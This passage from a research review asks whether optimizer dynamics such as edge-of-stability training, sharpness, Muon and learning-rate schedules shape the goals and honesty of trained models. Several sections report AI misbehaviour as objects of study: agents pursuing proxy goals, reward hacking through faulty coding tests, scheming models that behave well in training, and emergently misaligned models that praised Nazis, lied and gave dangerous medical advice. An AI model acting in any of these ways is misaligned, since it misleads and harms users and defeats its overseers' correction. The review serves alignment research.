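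They found persistent negative curvature at every model size. After the learning rate had warmed up, it was usually less than a tenth as strong as the largest positive curvature, a condition they call the edge of convexity. In the comparison of three sizes, this condition held at 26, 27 and 26 of the 30 checkpoints at the lowest learning rates. Estimates from a single batch exaggerate negative curvature because the most negative directions vary greatly from batch to batch. They therefore drew a new batch for each step of their estimate.

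This means that a language model in pretraining is not at a minimum of the loss, since the loss still curves downwards in some directions. Several theories of inductive bias use volume, free energy or sharpness to compare solutions where training has settled. Pretraining may stop before it reaches any such solution, in which case these theories describe, at most, solutions the model was moving towards. Negative curvature is evidence against treating the loss landscape as a bowl, but not against gradient flow, which also moves away from points with negative curvature.

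### Small batches

Whether a model trains at the edge of stability can depend on batch size, at least by Cai and colleagues' test. Their smallest model was at the edge for most of the constant-rate stage when each batch contained 512 or 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens. With 256 sequences, it was near the edge only at the first few checkpoints, and from step 3,600 onwards none of the learning rates they tried made the simulation diverge.

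Across five datasets, the threshold batch size for the edge of stability was strongly correlated (0.95) with the critical batch size, defined here as the largest batch whose final loss was within 0.3% of the best. Developers have a reason to train near the critical batch size, because larger batches let them use more processors at once. But the threshold was below the critical batch size for two datasets and above it for three, so a run near the critical batch size could be on either side of the threshold.

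Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, dispute that the edge disappears. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens, with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and ran a similar test that varied both the learning rate and the batch size. With the largest batches, stability depended on the learning rate alone. With the smaller ones, it depended mainly on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, as one would expect if noise caused the instability. In every case training was within about a factor of two of the limit.

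They suggest that Cai and colleagues' simulations were too short to detect this. Cai and colleagues ran 50 steps with small batches, which cover very little data, whereas Meterez and colleagues continued for up to 10% of the training tokens, or about 4,600 steps with batches of 64. An instability that grows by 1% per step would grow only 1.6-fold in 50 steps, but nearly 10²⁰-fold in 4,600.

The objection is strong, though the two studies also define the edge differently. A factor of two is much looser than Cai and colleagues' 10%, and Meterez and colleagues used an approximation that leaves out negative curvature. Both results could be right if small batches replace the limit on sharpness with a slower instability caused by noise. Training would then still exclude solutions whose curvature varies too much between batches.

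### When the learning rate falls

Developers normally reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which raises the limit on sharpness. Whether training returns to the edge depends on whether the sharpness catches up. Cai and colleagues cut the learning rate abruptly partway through runs that had mostly been at the edge, with these results:

| Rate before the cut | Rate after the cut | Later checkpoints at the edge |
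|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.0056 | 26 of 36 |
| 0.004 | 0.0028 | 7 of 36 |
| 0.002 | 0.0012 | None |
| 0.002 | 0.0009 | None |
| 0.002 | 0.0006 | None |
| 0.0005 | 0.00035 | None |

If the curvature had stayed the same after the learning rate was cut from 0.002 to 0.0012, the simulation should have remained stable at up to about 1.67 times the new rate. The median limit was 1.3 times the new rate, which suggests that the sharpness rose but had not fully adjusted to the lower rate when the run ended. Gradually decaying the learning rate had a similar effect and also weakened the negative curvature.

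Meterez and colleagues also saw runs leave the edge and become sharper as the learning rate decayed. They also tested how long a linearized copy of the network, which can change its outputs but cannot learn new internal features, could approximate the real one. A copy made 10% of the way through training predicted the fall in loss accurately for at most 0.3% of the token budget. A copy made at 90% did so for the remaining 10%, at all three batch sizes. The match was much worse with a constant learning rate.

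So a language model can spend much of pretraining at the edge and leave it near the end. The stability limit then affects the course of training more than where it ends, because in the last stage the model can move into regions that were previously too sharp for it. If the edge influences a model's final goals, it probably does so by changing what the model learns earlier, and that effect has to survive the learning rate decay. It might, since the linearized copies suggest that late pretraining changes a network's features rather little. How far the learning rate decays also matters for later stages, and *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that models forget less in fine-tuning after a shorter decay.

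### What changes under Muon

When gradient descent with step size η runs in a one-dimensional valley with curvature 2/η, each step lands at the mirror-image point on the other side, so the loss stays the same. The next step exactly reverses the last, and any larger step size would make training diverge. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the constant loss, the reversed steps and the threshold for divergence no longer coincide under Muon.

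Since Muon's steps have a fixed size, what matters is the curvature relative to the gradient. Let G be the sum of the gradient's singular values and c the curvature along the step. With the full batch,

change in loss ≈ −ηG + ½η²c

which is zero when c/G = 2/η. Noise turns the step partly away from the best direction, so that only a fraction ρ of the first term remains, and the balance point falls to 2ρ/η. If η = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, the loss stops falling on average when c/G reaches 10, instead of 100. Chen and colleagues call c/G the effective curvature. Their generalized sharpness is the largest value it could take for any step that Muon's size limit allows.

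They trained a model with 130 million parameters at four peak learning rates, mostly using Muon without momentum. The generalized sharpness approached 2/η during the constant-rate stage, so by this measure the edge of stability persists. The effective curvature reached its own, lower balance point sooner and stayed near it, while the loss kept falling over longer periods. But successive steps were almost at right angles rather than reversing direction. The cosine of the angle between them had a median between −0.05 and −0.03, whereas exact reversal would give −1. With the usual momentum, successive steps pointed in broadly the same direction (a median cosine of 0.71), though the loss was still roughly in balance.

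Chen and colleagues also doubled the learning rate partway through a run. This put the effective curvature 88% above its new balance point, but 1,000 updates later the gap was less than 1%. The run finished with a lower loss than the one that kept the original rate, even though doubling the rate at first caused the average step to increase the loss.

In runs with 1 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues recorded only the balance of the loss and the angle between steps. The balance held there too, but this does not show that the sharpness itself has reached a limit. They prove that the effective curvature cannot stay a fixed distance below its balance point if training keeps taking sizeable steps, using much the same argument as Litman's explanation of the edge.

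The lack of reversal matters because self-stabilization, as Damian and colleagues describe it, depends on the parameters jumping from side to side. The Muon runs could include some jumping that the measurement missed, since one angle summarizes a very large number of directions, and some layers showed more reversal than others. Still, the equations for the average path of gradient descent may not describe Muon, though a similar limit on sharpness seems to apply.

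### Reinforcement learning and frontier models

Much less is known about reinforcement learning, where goals such as reward-seeking would form according to many of the alignment arguments. Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023), in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used gradient descent rather than Adam to train small agents to play simplified Atari games. Agents using one algorithm, DQN, reached the edge of stability when they learned from a fixed store of recorded play. When they learned from their own play, the sharpness levelled off below the limit. Agents using a second algorithm, C51, showed no clear edge-of-stability behaviour, and when they learned from their own play, the sharpness at first rose far above the limit. These differences make it risky to extend results from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

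In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026) steered the reinforcement learning of language models towards flat regions. Their models became more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in 256 attempts, without losing accuracy on single attempts. Flatness can therefore affect how a model behaves after this training, but the result does not show whether ordinary reinforcement learning comes near a stability limit.

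Fine-tuning can also be stable on the new data and still raise a model's loss on pretraining text. Kalra and colleagues calculated how large a fine-tuning step OLMo-2 7B could take before this happened. When the new data were mostly mathematics, pretraining text was about ten times as sensitive to these steps as the other tasks were. Steps larger than the limit tended to improve the model's mathematics and worsen its results on a test of general knowledge.

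The largest model these studies tested directly for the limit on sharpness had 787 million parameters. At 7 billion, the only evidence is of rising sharpness. Frontier models are far larger. Granziol and Juarev's work suggests that measuring their curvature is feasible, but testing whether they were trained at the edge of stability would also require the checkpoints, optimizer state and learning-rate schedule from the training run, which frontier developers rarely release.

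## Whether flat solutions are simple ones

Research on optimizers mostly measures flatness. Large steps keep training away from sharp solutions, and gradient noise often pushes it towards flatter ones. Hubinger's simplicity argument instead assumes a bias towards goals with short descriptions. If flat solutions were also the ones with short descriptions, the limit on sharpness could supply that bias.

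### Precision and bits

The idea that flat solutions are simple goes back to 1994, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pointed out in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that a flat solution doesn't need precise weights. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. If it can move by 0.25 either way without much harm, two bits are enough to specify which quarter of the range it lies in. If it can move by only 0.001 either way, the range divides into 1,000 intervals, and specifying one takes about ten bits. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a box around each solution, inside which the loss stayed acceptable, and counted the bits as minus the logarithm of the box's volume.

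Their algorithm looked for the solution with the largest box. They tested it on a small classification task with some wrong labels, where the best possible rule misclassifies 9.27% of test points. Ten networks trained in the usual way had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above this. Ten trained with the new algorithm were at most 0.25 points above it, and each used only one of its hidden units. But the algorithm explicitly added the description length to the loss, which SGD does not do.

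By the same reasoning, higher curvature makes a solution's description longer. In a valley with curvature λ, the loss stays within ε of its minimum up to a distance of √(2ε/λ). Quadrupling the curvature halves this distance, which adds one bit to the description. The bits add up over all directions, whereas sharpness depends only on the direction with the highest curvature. If one solution has a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 directions, and another has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in the other 999, the second is 100 times as sharp, but its description is about 3,300 bits shorter.

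Neural networks also have directions in which the loss doesn't curve at all, and the original calculation breaks down there. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extended it to cover them. They give a solution a shorter code if it takes up more parameter volume, and prove that with n training examples the cost of describing a good solution grows as

λ log n

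where λ is now the learning coefficient from singular learning theory. Curvature affects only a term that doesn't grow with n. To match the 20 bits that a learning coefficient lower by 1 saves with a million examples, the curvature in a single direction would have to be about a trillion times smaller.

Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimated learning coefficients were harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing the weights less precisely, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. The link between parameter volume and description length therefore has good support, at least for a network as a whole, but sharpness is a much poorer guide to description length.

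The 20-bit advantage in the earlier example might not reduce sharpness. A shorter goal leaves more weights free to take any value, which adds flat directions but need not change the steepest one. The 20 bits could also come from twenty directions that are each a quarter as steep. In a network with a trillion parameters, a limit on sharpness would then affect both goals equally unless the steepest direction happened to be among those twenty. Nobody has measured how much curvature a goal contributes, so these figures only illustrate how weakly sharpness might depend on a goal's length.

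### One function, many sharpnesses

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues made the classic objection to equating flat solutions with simple ones in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). In the earlier model that multiplies its input by two weights, f(x) = abx, all perfect solutions have ab = 1 and compute the same function. But their sharpness, a² + b², is 2 at (1, 1), 100.01 at (10, 0.1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01).

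The same trick works in networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into a layer of such units by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling can turn any minimum where the loss has some curvature into an equivalent one that is arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks, rescaling can steepen many directions at once, so counting the steep directions doesn't avoid the problem.

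Raw volume has a different defect, which is that it can be infinite. In the model f(x) = abx, the solutions with ab within 0.01 of 1 form a strip along a curve. The part of the strip between a = 1 and a = 10 has an area of about 0.046. Each further tenfold increase in a adds the same area, so the total is infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that practically every minimum of a ReLU network has infinite volume in this sense, so raw volume can't be used to rank them. The volume hypothesis avoids this problem by weighting parameters according to the distribution of starting weights, which makes enormous weights extremely unlikely. Urdshals and colleagues avoid it by assuming a bounded parameter space.

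Rescaling shows that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness, but it doesn't show that training ends at lopsided solutions like (10, 0.1). In *minimal sharpness and l2 norm at stable learning rates*, Gonon et al. (2026) ran gradient descent on this two-weight loss from a fine grid of starting points. At every stable learning rate they tested, the median final sharpness was close to 2, the lowest possible value.

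The step size explains this. Gradient flow never changes the imbalance a² − b², but each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²(ab − 1)². With η = 0.5 and ab = 2, a single step removes a quarter of the imbalance. Finite steps therefore favour flat solutions here, but only among pairs (a, b) that give the same function.

### Flatness and generalization

Researchers responded to the rescaling objection with measures that rescaling doesn't affect. Adaptive sharpness, for example, measures how much the loss can rise when each weight changes in proportion to its size. Increasing both weights by 10% changes ab from 1 to 1.21 at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), so the loss rises equally, to about 0.022. Adding 0.1 to each weight instead would raise the loss to 0.022 at (1, 1) but to 0.52 at (10, 0.1).

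*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts how well larger models generalize. Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, it had either little correlation with test error or a negative one, meaning that flatter models did worse. Among 72 image classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, the flatter ones were consistently worse on images unlike the training data. Higher learning rates made these models flatter but probably also damaged useful features from pretraining. Sharpness was often a better indicator of the learning rate than of generalization.

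They also examined 50 copies of BERT that differed only in random seed, like the models Hubinger cites as evidence of path dependence. On one group of unfamiliar sentences, the accuracy of such copies ranged from 5% to 55%, but the correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04. This kind of case matters for alignment because training performance couldn't distinguish the models, and sharpness didn't help.

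One reason for these results may be that different measures of flatness favour different solutions. *On the geometry of flat minima* (2025) notes that flatness has no agreed definition. Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate the problem with diagonal linear networks, which Even and colleagues also studied. If the two weights behind each coefficient are equal, and under a simplifying assumption about the data, the sharpness is twice the largest coefficient, and the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, another measure of flatness, is twice the sum of the coefficients.

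The earlier example of a sparse solution with one coefficient of 1, and another with two coefficients of 0.7, shows the consequence:

| Measure | One coefficient of 1 | Two coefficients of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Total curvature | 2.0 | 2.8 |

The sparse solution is flatter when measured by total curvature but less flat when measured by sharpness. The stability limit for full-batch training depends on sharpness, which fits Even and colleagues' finding that large full-batch steps led to less sparse solutions.

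More recent tests have also found sharp solutions that generalize well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compared ordinary image classifiers with ones trained using weight decay, altered copies of the images, or sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer designed to find flat solutions. All three methods often produced models that were more accurate on test data yet sharper, even by measures robust to rescaling. In small artificial tasks, tightening the boundary between the classes was enough to increase sharpness, even when the network generalized perfectly.

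None of this directly refutes the link between flatness and simplicity. The traditional argument is that flat solutions are simple and that simple solutions generalize, and a poor correlation between flatness and generalization doesn't show which claim is wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues keep a version of the first claim, suggesting that sharper solutions can reflect more complex functions, which some tasks need.

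### When SGD prefers sharp solutions

SGD doesn't always favor flat solutions. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that SGD with small steps implicitly adds a penalty to the loss, based on the squared size of batch gradients. At a minimum of the loss, the full gradient is zero, so this penalty measures only gradient noise. SGD is therefore biased toward the solution with the least gradient noise, which may not be the flattest.

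They solved this problem exactly for networks whose layers only multiply by matrices, trained on labels with random errors. If the errors are independent and equally large for every output, gradient noise is proportional to total curvature, and SGD converges to the flattest solution. If some outputs have larger errors than others, SGD converges to a sharper solution, with no upper limit on its sharpness. Earlier proofs that label noise leads SGD to flat solutions covered only networks with one output, where errors cannot differ between outputs.

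Suppose a two-layer network has to copy two inputs to two outputs. Its flattest solution has a total curvature of 8. The formula gives a total curvature of 18.7 for the solution SGD tends toward if one output's label errors are ten times as large as the other's, and 146 if they are 100 times as large. This happens because a hidden unit's activity multiplies the errors of both outputs in the gradient, while an output weight passes back only its own output's errors. For the output with more accurate labels, SGD can reduce the gradient noise by making the hidden activity small and the output weight large. With a tenfold difference in errors, the weights for that output are about 0.38 and 2.7, which are lopsided like those in the rescaling objection.

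Xu and colleagues also trained several kinds of non-linear network, including transformers, and found that more unequal label noise led to sharper solutions. When they switched a linear network from SGD to the full-batch gradient partway through training, the sharpening stopped. They suggest the effect could help explain why transformers become sharper in training, since some words in a text are almost certain and others are very hard to predict. This explanation is speculative, and their theory covers only small learning rates, not training at the edge of stability.

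In the linear model, flat and sharp perfect solutions all compute the same function. The result removes a reason to assume that SGD favours flatness, but it doesn't show whether SGD is biased for or against simple functions.

### Solutions that share features

Something other than flatness must sometimes affect which solution training finds. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) reports two-layer networks for which some of the flattest solutions generalized badly, but algorithms that minimize sharpness still found ones that generalized well.

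Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, offer an explanation based on coherence, the extent to which different training examples curve the loss in the same directions. If Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss on example i, the overlap between two examples is

Sᵢⱼ = √Tr(HᵢHⱼ)

and the coherence is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix S divided by the largest curvature of any single example. If n examples all curve the loss equally along one shared direction, the coherence is n. If no two examples overlap, it is 1.

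An invented case with 100 examples, a step size of 0.1 and one example per batch shows why this affects stability. In one solution, every example has a curvature of 15 along the same direction. The full loss then has the same curvature, and every step halves the distance to the minimum. In another solution, each example has a curvature of 30 along its own direction. The full loss averages over the examples, so its curvature is only 0.3 in each of these directions, 50 times flatter than in the first solution. But whenever SGD draws an example, the step overshoots the minimum and doubles the distance to it along that example's direction, so training cannot stay at this solution.

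Chang and Khanna applied the idea to a two-layer network whose inputs are all 1 or −1, and whose label is the product of the first two. They constructed solutions that fit the data perfectly and have the same total curvature, but use different numbers of inputs. The network has a separate hidden unit for each combination of the inputs it uses. With two inputs there are four combinations, so about a quarter of the examples share each unit. With ten there are 1,024, so far fewer share each one. Coherence is roughly 256 times lower with ten inputs than with two, which makes the ten-input solution less stable under SGD.

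So SGD can be biased towards solutions with few features in a way that flatness doesn't explain, though the analysis only describes training close to a solution, and full training runs fit it less well. In theory, SAM should favour coherent solutions even more than SGD does. But in Chang and Khanna's own experiment, the strongest setting of SAM ended with a coherence of 66, compared with 134 for SGD, while the effective number of features fell only from 6.2 to 5.6.

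### Which examples benefit at the edge

The stability limit can also change how fast a network learns different parts of its data. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks, using the full-batch gradient and a step size of 0.01. When the sharpness reached its limit of 200, they split the run in two. One branch continued unchanged at the edge of stability. In the other, they halved the step size, which raised the limit to 400, so this branch left the edge until its sharpness reached the new limit. They compared the branches at equal values of step size times number of steps, so that smaller steps alone would not count as slower learning.

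They tracked four groups of 50 images:

| Group | How the researchers chose it | Branch that learned it faster |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Close to the average image of its class | Left the edge |
| Boundary | Similar images come from both classes | Left the edge |
| Outlying | Typical images shifted far away from the other class | Stayed at the edge |
| Mislabelled | Typical images with the wrong label | Stayed at the edge |

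One of two conditions Kwag and colleagues identify for a group to benefit from the edge is that its gradient lines up with the direction in which the loss curves most steeply, because oscillation in that direction drives self-stabilization. When the researchers moved the outlying images by the same distance but in random directions, their gradients no longer lined up and the advantage largely disappeared. An image therefore has to be unusual in the same way as other images to benefit.

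The group's gradient also has to persist. With squared error, the outlying images kept a sizeable gradient after the network had classified them correctly. With cross-entropy, the loss that language models normally use, their gradient shrank as the network became confident, and only the mislabelled images then benefited from the edge.

To check that the pattern did not depend on artificial outliers, the researchers measured all 10,000 ordinary training images. While the sharpness was still rising, an image's distance from the average of its class had almost no correlation with how well its gradient lined up with the steepest direction (−0.11). The correlation was 0.39 at the edge of stability, then fell and became negative later in training. The correlation at the edge shows that unusual images tend to meet the alignment condition there, but it doesn't show that the network learns them faster.

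Which images gain from training at the edge depends on the data. When the task was to distinguish cats from dogs, the boundary images were the furthest from their class averages, and they gained instead. The network that stayed at the edge also better resisted deliberately misleading changes to those images. When the researchers moved the artificial outliers further out, those gained instead, and the network that had left the edge better resisted such changes to boundary images. Each robustness result comes from a single run, but they suggest that studies of flatness disagree because the same limit on sharpness can help or harm a given ability, depending on which examples dominate the steepest direction.

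The number of classes limits how far the result extends. On small ImageNet images, the trade-off appeared with two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group learned faster after leaving the edge. With more classes, several steep directions compete and no single group dominates. The result may therefore not extend to language models, which choose among many thousands of possible next tokens. The researchers also didn't test Adam, because it rescales the curvature at every step.

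### Rare examples and goals

None of these experiments trained a model that pursues goals, so any conclusion about goals is an inference. If the optimizer changes which examples a network learns from most quickly, it could influence the model's goal even without a bias toward simple goals. Rare examples may matter most, because common ones often fit several goals equally well. In the coin game, moving the coin in a couple of percent of episodes was enough to correct the agent's goal. If an optimizer made the network learn from those episodes late, the habit of moving right would have more time to become established, and under high path dependence it might survive.

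Kwag and colleagues' two conditions suggest that this could happen only if the rare episodes pushed the parameters in a common direction and the agent kept making errors on them. Episodes with moved coins might meet both conditions for a while, but a collection of unrelated odd episodes probably would not.

Faster learning from unusual examples could also be harmful. The speedup also applied to the mislabelled images, and in reinforcement learning the equivalent of a wrong label is an episode that rewards the wrong behaviour. If a few faulty tests in a coding environment reward cheating, the same mechanism could help a model learn to cheat.

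It could do little about a model that is already scheming, because a schemer behaves well on rare training examples too. Any effect on scheming would have to come earlier, while training can still correct the model's proxy goals.

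## Whether optimizer settings change a model's goals and honesty

Researchers could test directly whether an optimizer setting changes a model's proxy goal by training models to the same level of performance under different settings, then putting them in situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. So far, most studies of models' goals have not varied the optimizer, and most optimizer studies have measured other properties.

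### What a test of goals looks like

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) shows how the second half of such an experiment works, using a coin game. The researchers trained an agent with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, then tested it with the coin moved away from its usual place by the right-hand wall. If the agent died or got stuck, it lacked the ability to play. An agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level could still play but was pursuing something other than the coin, which they call goal misgeneralization.

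Even an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it, so the researchers also calculated how often agents would have hit an invisible coin. Agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of the level hit it more often than that, so they were not ignoring it completely. The part of the network that chose actions and the part that predicted future reward also learned different proxies. So even in a simple video game, an agent may not have a single goal.

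Moving the coin in 2% of training levels helped. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level also helped, and was enough to make agents go for coins anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues found a proxy that was harder to remove in a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents were rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys were plentiful, the agents often collected them all before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless.

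A different training objective can also change the goal an agent learns. Training normally maximizes average reward, whereas *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers minimizing the worst-case regret, the largest gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right loses reward only in those levels, so its average is nearly perfect and imperfect training may never correct it. But its regret in those levels is as large as possible. The paper proves that approximate training can leave the wrong goal in place when it maximizes average reward, but not when it minimizes worst-case regret. In its experiments, regret-based methods were more robust to goal misgeneralization but did not always find the policy the theory describes.

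The random seed can also change which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of this maze. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, that the choice of channel was arbitrary, and that training with a different seed could change an agent's preferences.

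### Goals learned in sequence

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, used mazes to test whether early goals survive later training. They trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, then trained most of them to reach a different one. They tested 108 such agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never seen. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, in that a single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores.

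Here shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of Langosco and colleagues' result. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until the goal reaches a fixed total. Suppose the total is 4, all values start at zero and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is then already worth 2 because it is red, so a second stage of training on it raises red to 3 and ring to 1, while cross stays at 2. A red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring 4. In the model, an agent that goes to one of the two will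 choose the cross 73% of the time, although its latest training was on the ring. If the stages are reversed, the agent prefers the ring.

This is the most direct evidence that early goals can persist, as Hubinger's argument about high path dependence requires. But in these 108 pipelines the second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so agents lost no reward by still valuing the old one. A version of the predictive model that ignored the order of the stages also predicted preferences almost as well, which suggests that order explains only a small part of the variation. All agents used the same reinforcement learning algorithm, architecture and optimizer, with one seed per pipeline.

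The learning-rate comparison closest to the coin game uses image classification. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures of two digits. The dim digit always determined the label, and the bright one matched it in 97.5% of training images. Networks trained with higher learning rates relied more on the dim digit and did better when the bright one was no longer informative. The same pattern appeared with other datasets, architectures and optimizers. Barsbey and colleagues attribute it to the few training images in which the bright digit doesn't match the label, which networks confidently misclassify at high learning rates.

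Those images are about as rare as the 2% of levels with moved coins, so a higher learning rate might help an agent learn from such levels. But because some images conflict, a rule based on the dim digit already fits the training data better. The experiment therefore shows that the learning rate affects whether a network finds the rule that fits best, but not which rule it would learn if both fitted perfectly.

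### Fine-tuning to the same loss

Experiments on language models provide better-controlled evidence about the learning rate, though mostly about its effect on abilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on examples of good responses. *DataRx* (2026) reports that raising the learning rate of fine-tuning tenfold, from 0.00002 to 0.0002, made three models lose much more of their safety training on most tasks. The higher rate usually also improved accuracy on the new task, so the models may have become less safe because they learned more from the new data, not because larger steps favour a less safe solution.

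Comparing models at the same training loss removes this ambiguity and isolates the inductive bias. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) did this with four models of about 1 billion parameters in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They fine-tuned each model at a range of learning rates until it overfitted. They held the rate constant after a short warm-up so that differences in schedule would not affect the comparison. Throughout each run, they recorded the training loss and the average score on six tests of general ability.

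All the models lost some ability during fine-tuning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. At any given training loss, models trained at higher learning rates had lost more. Rofin and colleagues also measured the angle between the main directions in each model's activations before and after fine-tuning. At equal loss, the angle was larger at higher rates, which means large steps had led to a different solution, with internal features further from the original ones.

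Their explanation is that along a single step the features rotate in proportion to the step's length, while each further increment of length lowers the loss by less. As an invented example, suppose a step of length α rotates the features by α degrees and lowers the loss by α − ½α². One step of length 1 then lowers the loss by 0.5 and rotates the features by 1 degree. Steps of length 0.1 lower the loss by 0.095 each, so about 5.3 of them give the same improvement with only 0.53 degrees of rotation.

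A sharper starting point has the same effect as a larger step. Rofin and colleagues use this to explain catastrophic overtraining, in which more pretraining makes a model better before fine-tuning but worse after it. Learning-rate decay lets sharpness rise towards the end of pretraining, so later checkpoints should forget more. They estimated sharpness in large models by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Two of these models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, had been trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining. In both, estimated sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then climbed steeply. In the 3-billion-parameter model, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues find the evidence convincing but say that it doesn't prove causation.

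The update rule can have a similar effect. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that fine-tuning an Adam-pretrained model with Muon disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the frozen weights, narrowed the gap between the two optimizers.

So step size acts as an inductive bias in real language models, at least those of modest size. In these experiments, it changed the models' general ability. A high learning rate could damage a model's honesty in the same way if honesty depends on features that large steps also rotate, but neither study measured honesty or goals.

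Large learning rates helped the networks that Barsbey and colleagues trained but harmed Rofin and colleagues' language models. One possible reason is that the networks started from random weights and had to avoid learning to rely on a bad cue, while the language models already had good features that further training could damage. If so, advice about learning rates from one stage of training may be wrong for another.

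### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is closer to what alignment researchers worry about. It occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), such models have praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and given dangerous medical advice.

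Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a learning-rate schedule that would teach a model to give risky financial advice without making it misaligned more broadly. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on such advice. The paper covers 29 schedules, including some that lowered the rate smoothly, some that restarted it, and some that moved it up and down in cycles. Another model scored the fine-tuned models' answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100.

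The researchers searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. A large difference would suggest that some schedule had reached a better solution that fitted the data at least as well. With the 24 questions common in this research, the largest difference was 16 to 17 points. But the largest of many differences tends to be due to chance, and chance differences shrink as the number of questions grows. The largest difference fell to about 4 points with 200 everyday questions and about 2 points with 320 questions about harmful topics. On those 320 questions, training loss alone predicted the scores well, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.84 for two ways of scoring, and models that had learned the bad advice more thoroughly were more misaligned.

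This negative result is useful because the study measured broad behaviour and took account of the loss, but it covered only one model, one kind of data and runs of about 300 steps. Peak rates differed only by a factor of three among the schedules shown in most detail, and the study did not compare batch sizes or update rules. A difference as large as the one between SGD and Muon might still affect behaviour.

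It need not conflict with Rofin and colleagues' result either. The abilities their models lost had no part in the fine-tuning task, so damage to them was a side effect of the path training took. Broad misalignment may be much closer to what models learn from the bad data. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Soligo and colleagues suggesting that a model needs a smaller change in its weights to become misaligned in general than in one domain, and that the general solution is also more stable. That would be a strong inductive bias towards general misalignment, and changes of schedule may be too weak to overcome it.

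*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes evidence that the misalignment scores shift substantially when a different model judges the same answers or when the threshold changes. The scores also fail to separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. This matters when comparing learning rates, because higher rates cause more forgetting, and a model that has lost ability might look misaligned.

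### Changing the data instead

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment during fine-tuning. One method penalized changes in the model's outputs, measured by the KL divergence from the original model, and another penalized changes in its activations. Two others induced the bad trait during training, so that training would be less likely to build it into the weights. One of these added an "evil" direction, called a persona vector, to the activations, and the other told the model that it was malicious. The remaining methods mixed ordinary helpful answers into the training data.

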